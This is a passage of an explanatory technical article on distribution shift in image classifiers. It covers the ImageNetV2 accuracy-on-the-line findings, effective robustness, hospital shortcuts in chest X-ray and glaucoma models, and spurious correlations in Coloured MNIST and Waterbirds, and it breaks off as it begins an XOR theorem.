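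ImageNetV2 has wrong labels too. Volkov and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and another model, SigLIP2, gave the same answer on 6,801 of its pictures, and that this answer contradicted the label 11.15% of the time. On ImageNet, when the two models agreed, their answer contradicted the corrected label only 4.74% of the time. If their shared answers are wrong equally often on ImageNetV2, at least 436 of its 10,000 labels are wrong. This doesn't show that ImageNetV2's labels are worse than ImageNet's, so it doesn't explain the drop, but it matters for anyone who studies the remaining errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that 67% of the ImageNetV2 pictures that all 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers misclassified were mislabeled.

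### Accuracy on the line

The straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted can't hold everywhere. For a model with 10% accuracy on the old images, it predicts minus 9% on the new ones. They got a better fit by rescaling both accuracies with the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The line is then

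Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

In an invented example with slope a = 1 and intercept b = −0.35, a model with 76% ID accuracy has a probit value of 0.71. Subtracting 0.35 gives 0.36, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 64%. For a model with 90% ID accuracy, the probit value falls from 1.28 to 0.93, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 82%. The gap between ID and OOD accuracy is 12 points for the first model and 8 for the second, although the probit value falls by the same amount for both.

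The invented line is close to one fitted to real results. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fitted a line to results from 50 ImageNet networks and found a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309 for ImageNetV2. That line also gives 64% and 82% for these two models.

Between the two invented models, 14 extra points of ID accuracy come with about 18 extra points of OOD accuracy, only because the second test is harder and percentages bunch up near 100. Recht and colleagues' slope of 1.11 could arise the same way. A slope above 1 in percentages is therefore weak evidence against overfitting, and the stable ranking of models is better evidence. Engstrom and colleagues' correction also reduced the slope to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09.

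Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked how far the pattern extends beyond re-collected test sets. They trained or downloaded more than 3,000 models, including old methods such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, and plotted OOD against ID accuracy on the probit scale. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the fitted line accounts for.

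| Training data | OOD test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes drawn from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-rendered objects | The same objects with other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
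| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it along the same line. This held even for models trained on 1% of CIFAR-10. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy at a fixed rate, whichever of these changes produced the improvement.

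General theory doesn't predict such a regular pattern. The total variation bound, for instance, allows almost any out-of-distribution score when two datasets are easy to tell apart.

### Where a line could come from

Recht and colleagues offered a toy explanation. Suppose that every image has a difficulty τ, every model has a skill s, and the model gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ). If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy on the whole test set is

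Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

On each test set, a model's probit accuracy is then a linear function of its skill, so its probit accuracy on the new set is a linear function of its probit accuracy on the original. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied in difficulty, the slope is 1 and the intercept is negative, as in the invented example. The weak point is the assumption that the same images are hard for all models, which is much of what needs explaining.

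Miller and colleagues started from the data instead. In their model there are two classes, and each input is a list of d numbers scattered around the class's centre, which is μ for one class and −μ for the other. The scatter is a bell curve of width σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy

Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) )

The shift multiplies the centre by α, pushes it a distance β in a random direction, and multiplies the scatter by γ. Scaling the centre and scatter multiplies every classifier's probit accuracy by α/γ. The random push adds a term that depends on the angle between the push and θ. When d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights chosen independently of it, so this term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. All linear classifiers then lie close to one line with slope α/γ.

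That line has no intercept, so a model with 50% ID accuracy should also get about 50% OOD. On ImageNetV2, the actual line gives such a model 38%. The theory is more useful for suggesting when a line should break down, such as when a shift changes the shape of the scatter as well as its width. To test this, Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10's test images. R² was 0.44 when the noise was independent for every pixel and 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

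They reported other exceptions. On slides of tumour tissue from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. On wildlife photographs, the clear trend disappeared when the ID data were split differently. Even a tight linear trend describes only average accuracy, so models that are better overall can still do worse on some groups of images.

### Effective robustness

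The line gives a fairer way to compare models than the OOD gap does. In the invented example, the 90% model has a smaller gap than the 76% model, but only because it is a better classifier overall. Both do exactly as well on the new data as the line predicts. Effective robustness, a measure that Miller and colleagues credit to earlier work by Taori and colleagues, is a model's OOD accuracy minus this prediction:

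effective robustness = OOD accuracy − Φ( a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b )

Both of those models have an effective robustness of zero. A third model with 76% ID accuracy and 70% OOD accuracy lies 6 points above the line, because the line predicts 64%.

Effective robustness makes sense only alongside the two accuracies, because a model can have a high value without being useful. Miller and colleagues point out that anyone can get above the line by mixing a good model with random guesses. The invented model that scores 90% ID and 82% OOD would score about 45% and 41% if half its answers were replaced with random guesses among 1,000 classes. The line predicts only 32% OOD accuracy for a model with 45% ID accuracy, so the degraded model has an effective robustness of 9 points.

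Miller and colleagues cite earlier tests in which many techniques meant to make models robust, including special training procedures and distorting the training images, did no better than ERM on ImageNetV2 and the satellite images. Training on other data sometimes helps. Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from other models on the wildlife photographs, but stayed on the usual line for the satellite images.

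Recent models also do better on ImageNetV2 than the old line predicts. Guo's comparison includes 22 CLIP-type networks, which learn from captioned web images, and 14 others pretrained on up to billions of images. Together, these models average 79% on ImageNet and 72% on ImageNetV2. The line Baek and colleagues fitted predicts about 67.5% on ImageNetV2 for a model that scores 79% on ImageNet, so the newer models are about 4 or 5 points above it. This is a rough comparison of averages, but the 7-point drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 is clearly smaller than the drop of about 11 points for similarly accurate models in 2019.

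### Estimating accuracy without labels

Fitting the line for a new dataset requires labels, but with labels, accuracy can be measured directly. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line without labels, using the agreement between two models, which is the share of inputs for which they give the same answer, right or wrong. When accuracy lay on a line, the agreement between pairs of neural networks did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. For ImageNetV2, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274.

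The simplest version of their method works like this:

1. Run a set of networks on labelled ID images and on unlabelled images from the new source.
2. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees, once on the ID images and once on the new ones.
3. Fit a line to these pairs of numbers on the probit scale.
4. Apply the line's slope and intercept to each network's ID accuracy.

For a network with 76% ID accuracy, the agreement line predicts 66% accuracy on ImageNetV2, while the real accuracy line gives 64%. A refined version, which also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the new images, was off by an average of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2 and 1.3 on the satellite images. Using snapshots of a single network at different stages of training instead of separate models also worked, with an average error of 3.6 points on ImageNetV2.

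Nobody had a good reason to expect this, and the two lines don't match for other kinds of model, such as random forests. Like any method without labels from the new data, this one can't work for every shift. If all the networks relied on the same shortcut, they might still agree after the shortcut stopped working, and the accuracy estimate would be too high.

But users can often tell when the method's estimates are unreliable. On the tumour slides and wildlife photographs, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a tight line. Agreement can be checked without labels, so a user could have seen that the estimates, which were off by about 5 points on average, were unreliable. *ALSA* (2025), a later method that also needs no labels from the new data, kept its average error below 10 points on every dataset in its tests, while the older methods it was compared with exceeded that on at least one.

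### How label noise can reverse the trend

In all these cases, higher ID accuracy was at least a reasonable guide to which models would do better on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced cases where it was a bad guide. They used satellite images of 30 kinds of object and arranged the training set so that the type of object was correlated with the region of the world. They also randomly corrupted each label with probability one half, and trained more than 400 networks. Among the networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

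The trend depended on both the label noise and the memorising. With clean labels it was positive again, despite the correlation with region. It was also positive, though weaker, when networks trained on noisy labels had not fitted all of them, for instance because training stopped early. On handwritten digits whose colour partly predicted the label, the trend was likewise positive at low levels of noise and negative at high levels.

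A model can memorise a wrong label only by giving weight to something other than the picture's core features, such as irrelevant background details, because the core features indicate the right label. These extra weights do little harm on in-distribution data, where the details vary at random and their effects mostly cancel. If the details in a new dataset all shift against the weights, the effects add up. For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues proved that under these conditions a shifted example is misclassified with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ grows roughly in proportion to the number of irrelevant features the model uses.

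More training data can make this worse. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a model has to memorise 200 errors in a training set of 1,000 and 20,000 in one of 100,000. In a simulation with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, larger training sets raised accuracy on data from the training distribution but lowered it on data from other distributions.

Sanyal and colleagues made these conditions deliberately harsh. They corrupted far more labels than the 12% that Volkov and colleagues found to be wrong in ImageNet's validation set, and they built the link between object and region into the data. Nobody has relabelled ImageNet's training images with the same care, but if their labels are about as bad, that much noise has not been enough to disrupt the linear relationship between models' accuracy on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2. The danger is greater when someone trains a large network to fit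 every label in a carelessly labelled dataset and then picks the version with the best held-out score.

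## Chest X-rays and eye photographs from other hospitals

Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 to match ImageNet as closely as they could, but datasets from different hospitals are not matched in this way. Hospitals use different scanners, treat different patients and follow different labelling rules, and pneumonia can be almost thirty times as common in one hospital's X-rays as in another's. When researchers pool such images, image features that identify the hospital also predict the label, so a network can use them as a shortcut.

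Some of a model's errors at a new hospital may come only from a misplaced cut-off, as with the scanner that halved every score. A few dozen labelled images are often enough to correct the cut-off, but they don't restore an AUC that has fallen.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 112,120 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of care providers in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. These are the AUCs on images kept out of training:

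| Training images | Test at NIH | Test at Mount Sinai | Test in Indiana | Test on NIH and Mount Sinai mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The NIH network scored 0.107 lower than Mount Sinai's own network on Mount Sinai's images, while the Mount Sinai network scored only 0.033 lower than NIH's own network on NIH's images. Neither network did detectably worse on the Indiana images than on images from its own hospital, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the margin of error there is about 0.08.

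Some of the loss may come from differences in the labels and patients rather than the images. In the Mount Sinai data, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sources used. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays also came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

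### Why pooled data reward a hospital detector

The network trained on both sources did about as well at each hospital as that hospital's own network. Its AUC was 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai, but 0.931 on the mixed test set. The mixed set is easier because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images are positive for pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of NIH's.

Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. Let a be the share of all positive images that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of all negative images that come from NIH. If we draw one positive and one negative at random, the rule ranks them correctly when the positive comes from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH, which has probability a·b. When both come from the same hospital, the scores tie and count half. So

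AUC = a·b + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (a + b)/2

Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 positives (91.5%), and NIH supplied 110,767 of the 138,648 negatives (79.9%). A rule that uses only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, is therefore right for 73.1% of positive-negative pairs and ties on 25.2%. Ties count as half, so its AUC is 0.731 + 0.126 = 0.857. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 for the same rule on their test images. Both figures are higher than the trained network's AUC within either hospital.

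The same arithmetic explains the 0.931. Only about a quarter of the pairs come from a single hospital, so the network's weaker ranking of those pairs lowers the overall score only slightly. To reach 0.931, it must have correctly ranked at least 97% of the pairs with a Mount Sinai positive and an NIH negative. Some of that may reflect sicker patients at Mount Sinai. The network trained on Mount Sinai alone could not have learned the contrast between the hospitals, yet it scored 0.862 on the mixed set. Training on both hospitals raised the mixed-set score by another 0.07 but barely raised the score within Mount Sinai.

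Under empirical risk minimisation (ERM), a model can lower its training loss by identifying which hospital an image came from. Classifiers usually minimise the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A model that predicts the overall pneumonia rate of 10.3% for every image has an average log loss of 0.331. Predicting each hospital's own rate instead reduces the loss by about a third, to 0.224, without using any information about the patient's lungs.

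Networks can also easily recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of 99.95% of test images from NIH, 99.98% from Mount Sinai and 95.6% from Indiana. One strong cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token wouldn't have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

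Even training at one hospital doesn't remove such cues. A network could tell whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai was taken in an inpatient ward or the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and 41.1% of the ward patients had pneumonia compared with 32.8% in the emergency department.

To test whether networks exploit differences in disease rates, Zech and colleagues drew five training cohorts. Every cohort had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. The formula above gives the AUC of the hospital-only rule for each cohort.

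| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital-only AUC | Network's AUC on both hospitals | Network's AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from the two hospitals it was trained on. The improvement did not carry over to Indiana, where every unbalanced cohort gave lower scores than the balanced one. Indiana had 39 positives, so the decline there could be partly chance, but the improvement at the training hospitals is well outside the margin of error.

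Adding a second hospital's images to the training data can therefore worsen a model's results as well as improve them. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this with four public collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnostic labels. For each pair of hospitals, they measured accuracy in four groups, the ill and the healthy at each hospital, and recorded the lowest of the four accuracies. In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), this worst-group accuracy fell when they added training images from the second hospital, even though two of the four groups came from that hospital.

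Worst-group accuracy depends on the cut-off, so a fall doesn't prove that the network got worse at ranking patients. But in 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whom a rule based only on the hospital would classify correctly and fell for the rest, as we would expect if the network had started to use the hospital. Compton and colleagues also tried discarding images until the disease was equally common at both hospitals. This often helped, but sometimes the balanced set gave a worse result than the images from one hospital alone.

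### COVID-19 classifiers with positives and negatives from different sources

Early in the pandemic, many researchers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients and took their negatives from elsewhere. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021), for instance, examined networks using 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 1,069 X-rays of other pneumonia from before the disease emerged. If all the positives come from one source and all the negatives from another, a and b are both 1, and the source-only rule has an AUC of 1. Reweighting can't break the link between source and diagnosis in that case, because there are no exceptions to give more weight to.

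DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on a dataset built this way. The networks did very well on held-out images. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the three worked, reported that the networks' accuracy fell by half on a second dataset meant to represent new hospitals.

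DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps often highlighted the left-right markers, the corners of the image or the patient's diaphragm, sometimes along with the lungs and sometimes instead of them. Text on the image and the patient's position also influenced the networks. A saliency map alone is weak evidence of what a network relies on, but these networks also failed on new data, and the corners and markers were among the cues that identified the hospital in Zech and colleagues' images.

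They had expected their second dataset to be safer because its images came from a single region, but networks trained on it lost about as much accuracy when tested elsewhere. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) later looked for specific cues in four COVID-19 datasets, using networks trained to respond to one cue at a time. Image sharpness and contrast both predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in the three datasets curated by medical professionals.

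One classifier performed about as well on those three datasets as on images from its home source. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later images from the home source and of 0.81, 0.82 and 0.79 on the other three. The model used the same cut-off everywhere, and its sensitivity, the share of infected patients it flagged, was 45% to 52%, so it missed about half of the infected patients even at its home source.

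A network can also do worse on a second dataset from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, used two sets of COVID-19 X-rays from one institution. The collection periods overlapped, but the second ran almost a year longer. A network trained on part of the first set had an AUC of 0.76 on the rest of that set and 0.67 on the second.

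### Glaucoma in three sets of eye photographs

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it in photographs of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, ran a full cross-dataset evaluation with three public collections of 485 to 705 photographs each. They trained five network designs on each collection with three random seeds per design, for a total of 45 networks. The table gives the mean AUC over designs and seeds.

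| Training set | Test on ACRIMA | Test on ORIGA | Test on RIM-ONE DL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRIMA | 0.998 | 0.702 | 0.660 |
| ORIGA | 0.742 | 0.808 | 0.758 |
| RIM-ONE DL | 0.635 | 0.716 | 0.932 |

The networks' mean score was 0.913 on data from the source they were trained on and 0.702 on data from other sources, a drop of 0.211 (95% interval 0.135 to 0.286). On every test set, the networks trained on data from the same source did best, so differences in test difficulty can't account for the whole drop. All five network designs dropped by at least 0.179. InceptionV3 dropped least, mainly because it scored lower than the others on data from its training source.

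The home scores may be too high. None of the collections identifies patients, so one eye of a patient may have been in the training set and the other in the test set. That could help explain ACRIMA's nearly perfect home score of 0.998. Without ACRIMA, the drop is 0.133, still clearly above zero. Labelling rules also differed between the collections, so some of the drop in AUC may come from disagreement about what counts as glaucoma.

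Pooling two collections for training didn't improve performance on the third. The mean AUC was 0.695, compared with 0.702 for networks trained on a single collection. Pooling beat training on the worse of the two collections by 0.034 but trailed training on the better one by 0.048. Without labels from the new hospital, there is no way to tell which collection is better, so pooling has some value as a way to avoid relying on the worse one alone.

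Pooling did worst when RIM-ONE DL was the test set, lowering the AUC by 0.038. In that case the networks were trained on ACRIMA, where 56% of the photographs show glaucoma, and ORIGA, where 26% do. Predicting glaucoma only from which collection a photograph came from gives an AUC of 0.66 on that pool. On the other two pools, where pooling made little difference, it gives 0.60 and 0.56. The networks may have learned to recognise the collection, as Zech and colleagues' networks learned to recognise the hospital, but three pools are too few to show this.

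Colour explained part of the drop. ACRIMA's photographs are a saturated orange-red, RIM-ONE DL's are darker and redder, and ORIGA's are more yellow-brown. Rahman and colleagues tried adjusting each photograph so that the average and spread of its lightness and colour matched those of the training set. This raised the mean AUC on other collections from 0.702 to 0.755 and hardly changed the AUC on photographs from the training collection. Making larger random changes to brightness and colour during training worked about as well (0.754). Each method removed about a quarter of the drop. A simpler correction that only equalises the average red, green and blue did not improve the AUC.

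On a fourth collection, G1020, every network performed at chance, with a mean AUC of 0.493. Networks trained on G1020 itself also got only 0.523 there, which shows that distribution shift doesn't account for the whole loss. Doctors judge glaucoma partly by the share of the optic disc that its hollow centre, the cup, takes up, and in G1020 this ratio barely differed between eyes labelled ill and eyes labelled healthy. Either the labels depend on something that the cropped photographs don't show, or the processing removed it.

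### Lost ranking and misplaced cut-offs

Rahman and colleagues chose each network's cut-off on validation images from the collection it was trained on. On the other collections, sensitivity fell from 0.831 to 0.726. Specificity, the share of healthy eyes correctly classified as healthy, fell from 0.870 to 0.506, so the networks flagged about half of the healthy eyes. Networks trained on ACRIMA and tested on RIM-ONE DL had a sensitivity of 0.917 but a specificity of only 0.187, because they classified most images as glaucoma.

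A misplaced cut-off caused part of this result. Thirteen of the 15 ACRIMA networks ranked the ACRIMA validation images perfectly, so a wide range of cut-offs worked equally well there and the choice among them was arbitrary. Rahman and colleagues therefore reset every cut-off using labels for 10% of the new collection, or 48 to 70 photographs. For the ACRIMA networks on RIM-ONE DL, specificity rose to 0.602 and sensitivity fell to 0.606.

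Averaged over all pairs of collections, specificity rose from 0.506 to 0.670 and sensitivity fell from 0.726 to 0.609. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the two, rose only from 0.616 to 0.639. A rough calculation shows why it could hardly have risen further. If the scores of ill and healthy patients follow two bell curves of equal width, the highest balanced accuracy that any cut-off can reach is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2 )

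With an AUC of 0.702, the best cut-off would give a balanced accuracy of 0.65. The networks' balanced accuracy was 0.85 on their own dataset and 23 points lower on other datasets, and a better cut-off could recover about 3 of those points. The other 20 or so were lost because the networks were worse at ranking eyes with glaucoma above healthy ones. In a screening programme where 3.5% of people have glaucoma, only 6% of the people flagged by a test with the new sensitivity and specificity would have the disease.

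A network's AUC can stay nearly the same on outside data while its sensitivity and specificity change. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) includes a network that separates COVID-19, influenza and normal lungs on CT scans. Its AUC was 0.91 on its own data and 0.90 on outside data, but sensitivity fell from 87.9% to 83.4% and specificity rose from 87.2% to 91.2%. A hospital could restore the original sensitivity by lowering the cut-off, and would probably lose little more than the specificity it had gained.

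A badly placed cut-off alone moves sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions, so if both fall, the network has almost certainly become worse at ranking the images. *Efficacy of a comprehensive binary classification model* (2021) describes a network for finding lesions in images from a swallowed camera. Its sensitivity fell from 97.2% on internal test images to 89.7% on external ones, its specificity from 98.7% to 76.0%, and its AUC from 0.998 to 0.922, so no new cut-off could restore both sensitivity and specificity.

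Lost ranking is harder to repair because one must first find its cause. *Detection of subclinical atherosclerosis by image-based deep learning on chest x-ray* (2024) describes a network that predicts calcium in the heart's arteries. Its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.77 on outside patients. The results give no sign that unfamiliar equipment caused the drop. Two X-ray machine models produced 49% of the outside images and only 12.5% of the training images, but the AUC on images from those two models was also 0.77. That sample was small, with an interval from 0.62 to 0.92.

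### How large the loss usually is

A drop of 0.21 is larger than most published ones. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that researchers had tested on outside data. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* that more than 80% did worse on that data and 24% did substantially worse. Suleman and colleagues set the threshold for a substantial loss at 0.10 in AUC. Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022), could compare internal and external scores in 77 studies. The average loss was 6%, and results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

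Suleman and colleagues' own review covers newer work on CT and MRI and finds a median AUC drop of only about 0.03. It includes just six studies, four of which give an AUC for both settings. The AUC of a commercial system for finding prostate cancer fell from 0.95 to 0.91, and the accuracy of a network that classifies bone metastases fell from 92.3% to 91.1%. A network for neck fractures had the largest loss. Its specificity fell from 94% to 70% in a group of older patients, while its sensitivity stayed at about 85%.

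These figures probably understate how much worse a network trained on one small dataset performs at a new hospital. Researchers who run an external test have often prepared for it by training on images from several centres, and they may be less likely to publish a failure. Rahman and colleagues trained on a few hundred photographs at a time and took no special precautions in their main experiment.

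How well a model transfers also depends on the kind of data. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists brain-scan models that did as well on outside data as on their original data, including one whose accuracy was 96.4% on its original data and 98.2% on data from a hospital in Jammu, India. Models that used speech recordings transferred less well, and the AUC of one fell from 0.98 to 0.78. When a set of models was tested on speakers of a language missing from the training data, balanced accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65%.

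A single external score can also hide differences in how well a system detects each condition. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026), a clinical trial protocol, reports AUCs on outside data of 0.96 for pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) and 0.81 for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). At the chosen cut-offs, the system found every pneumothorax but only 55% of atelectasis cases.

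A model can score well on data from other hospitals without recognising the disease. Zech and colleagues point out that many of the NIH images labelled as pneumothorax show a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A network that detects the tube could do well at every hospital that uses this treatment, but it would miss newly arrived patients who don't have a tube yet and most need the diagnosis.

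## Coloured digits, birds and XOR: why training settles on the easy cue

Zech and colleagues showed that recognising the hospital helped on their pooled X-rays, but they could not know whether the lungs alone held enough information for a correct diagnosis. Researchers avoid this uncertainty by building datasets in which they set the strength of the spurious correlation. These experiments show that networks rely on the wrong feature for different reasons. In some datasets, the shortcut is the most accurate rule that the training data allow. In others, a core feature would give perfect answers, but the network still learns the shortcut. Features that never correlated with the label can also reduce a network's accuracy.

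### When colour is the better predictor

MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned it into Coloured MNIST, where the task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They built it in three steps:

1. Label each image "low" or "high" according to its digit.
2. Reverse the label of a random 25% of the images.
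3. Colour the digit green if the label is "low" and red if it is "high", but use the wrong colour for a fixed share of images.

The digit's colour matched its label in 80% of images in one training set and 90% in another, or about 85% overall, but in only 10% of test images. Its shape matched the label 75% of the time in all three sets. An ordinary network reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. The same kind of network trained on greyscale images reached 73.0% on the test set.

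Suppose a training image shows a green 7. The shape suggests "high", and shape is right three times as often as it is wrong. The colour suggests "low", and colour is right 85 times for every 15 times it is wrong. Because the colour was chosen from the final label without regard to the shape, the two odds can simply be divided:

odds of "low" = (0.85/0.15) ÷ (0.75/0.25) = 5.67 ÷ 3 = 1.89

The label is therefore "low" with 65% probability. The same calculation applies whenever shape and colour conflict, so the best possible rule for the training distribution always follows the colour. This rule is right 85% of the time on new images from that distribution, compared with 75% for a rule that follows the shape. On the test set, the colour rule is right 10% of the time.

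More training images of the same kind can't help, because they only bring the network closer to this rule. The 17.1% is a sign of imperfect learning. A network would get that score if it followed the shape in about one in nine cases where shape and colour conflict, and the colour otherwise. The network must also have memorised some training labels, since no rule can get more than 85% right on new images.

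Coloured MNIST is a case of concept shift. A green 7 is probably "low" in training and almost certainly "high" in the test set. Without the second step, which flips some labels at random, the digit would determine the label everywhere, and changing the colours would be only covariate shift. Colour predicts the label better in one training set than in the other, while shape predicts it equally well in both. Invariant risk minimisation, the training method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, uses this difference, but ordinary training on the pooled images does not.

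Even the best rule for the training distribution makes some use of the shape. When shape and colour agree, they are right 94% of the time, but when they conflict, the colour is right only 65% of the time. Log loss is lower when a model gets these probabilities right, so training favours learning the shape even though it never changes which label the rule predicts.

### When the bird would have been enough

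In Waterbirds, the core feature is sufficient. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In training, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background. In the test set, half of each class appears on each background. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) lists the size of each group:

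| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of the training images correctly, but none of those in the two mismatched groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Waterbirds on land are the harder group, because they make up only 1.6% of the training birds on land, while landbirds make up 15% of those on water.

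Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, with ERM. They report its accuracy on the worst of the four groups and its average accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training set and so measures in-distribution performance.

| Training | Average, test (%) | Worst group, training images (%) | Worst group, test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early | 93.8 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
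| With a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Until it fitted the training set | 97.3 | 100.0 | 60.0 |

The network that stopped training early misclassified almost every image in its worst group, even those it had trained on, so it had evidently learned the background first. Further training corrected all its mistakes on the training images, but it still misclassified 40% of new images from the worst group. It had apparently memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning to recognise the birds. This is hard to see from its average accuracy of 97.3%, because relying on the background alone would score only about two points lower.

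*Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) reports how the result depends on the strength of the correlation:

| Training birds on the matching background (%) | Mean accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 93.1 | 84.4 |
| 80 | 91.0 | 83.4 |
| 90 | 88.1 | 76.4 |
| 95 | 85.6 | 71.3 |
| 99 | 75.7 | 48.7 |
| 100 | 66.8 | 30.3 |

Worst-group accuracy falls by 13 points between 70% and 95%, and by another 41 points between 95% and 100%, as the last exceptions disappear. At 100%, the bird and the background fit the training labels equally well, like rules A and B in the number example. Which one the network uses then depends on which training tends to find first.

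Gradient-based training tends to find simple decision rules before complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) includes a clean test that shows an extreme case, using a Dominoes dataset. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half shows something harder to classify, such as a car or a truck. In training, both halves predicted the label perfectly. When the halves conflicted in the test images, worst-group accuracy was 0%, because the network had relied only on the digit.

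### A theorem about XOR

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a small network behaves this way in a setting simple enough to analyse fully. Each example has d inputs, all +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, which is "yes" if they differ and "no" if they are equal. The third input matches the label with probability 1 − λ, so λ is the share of exceptions. The remaining inputs are random noise.

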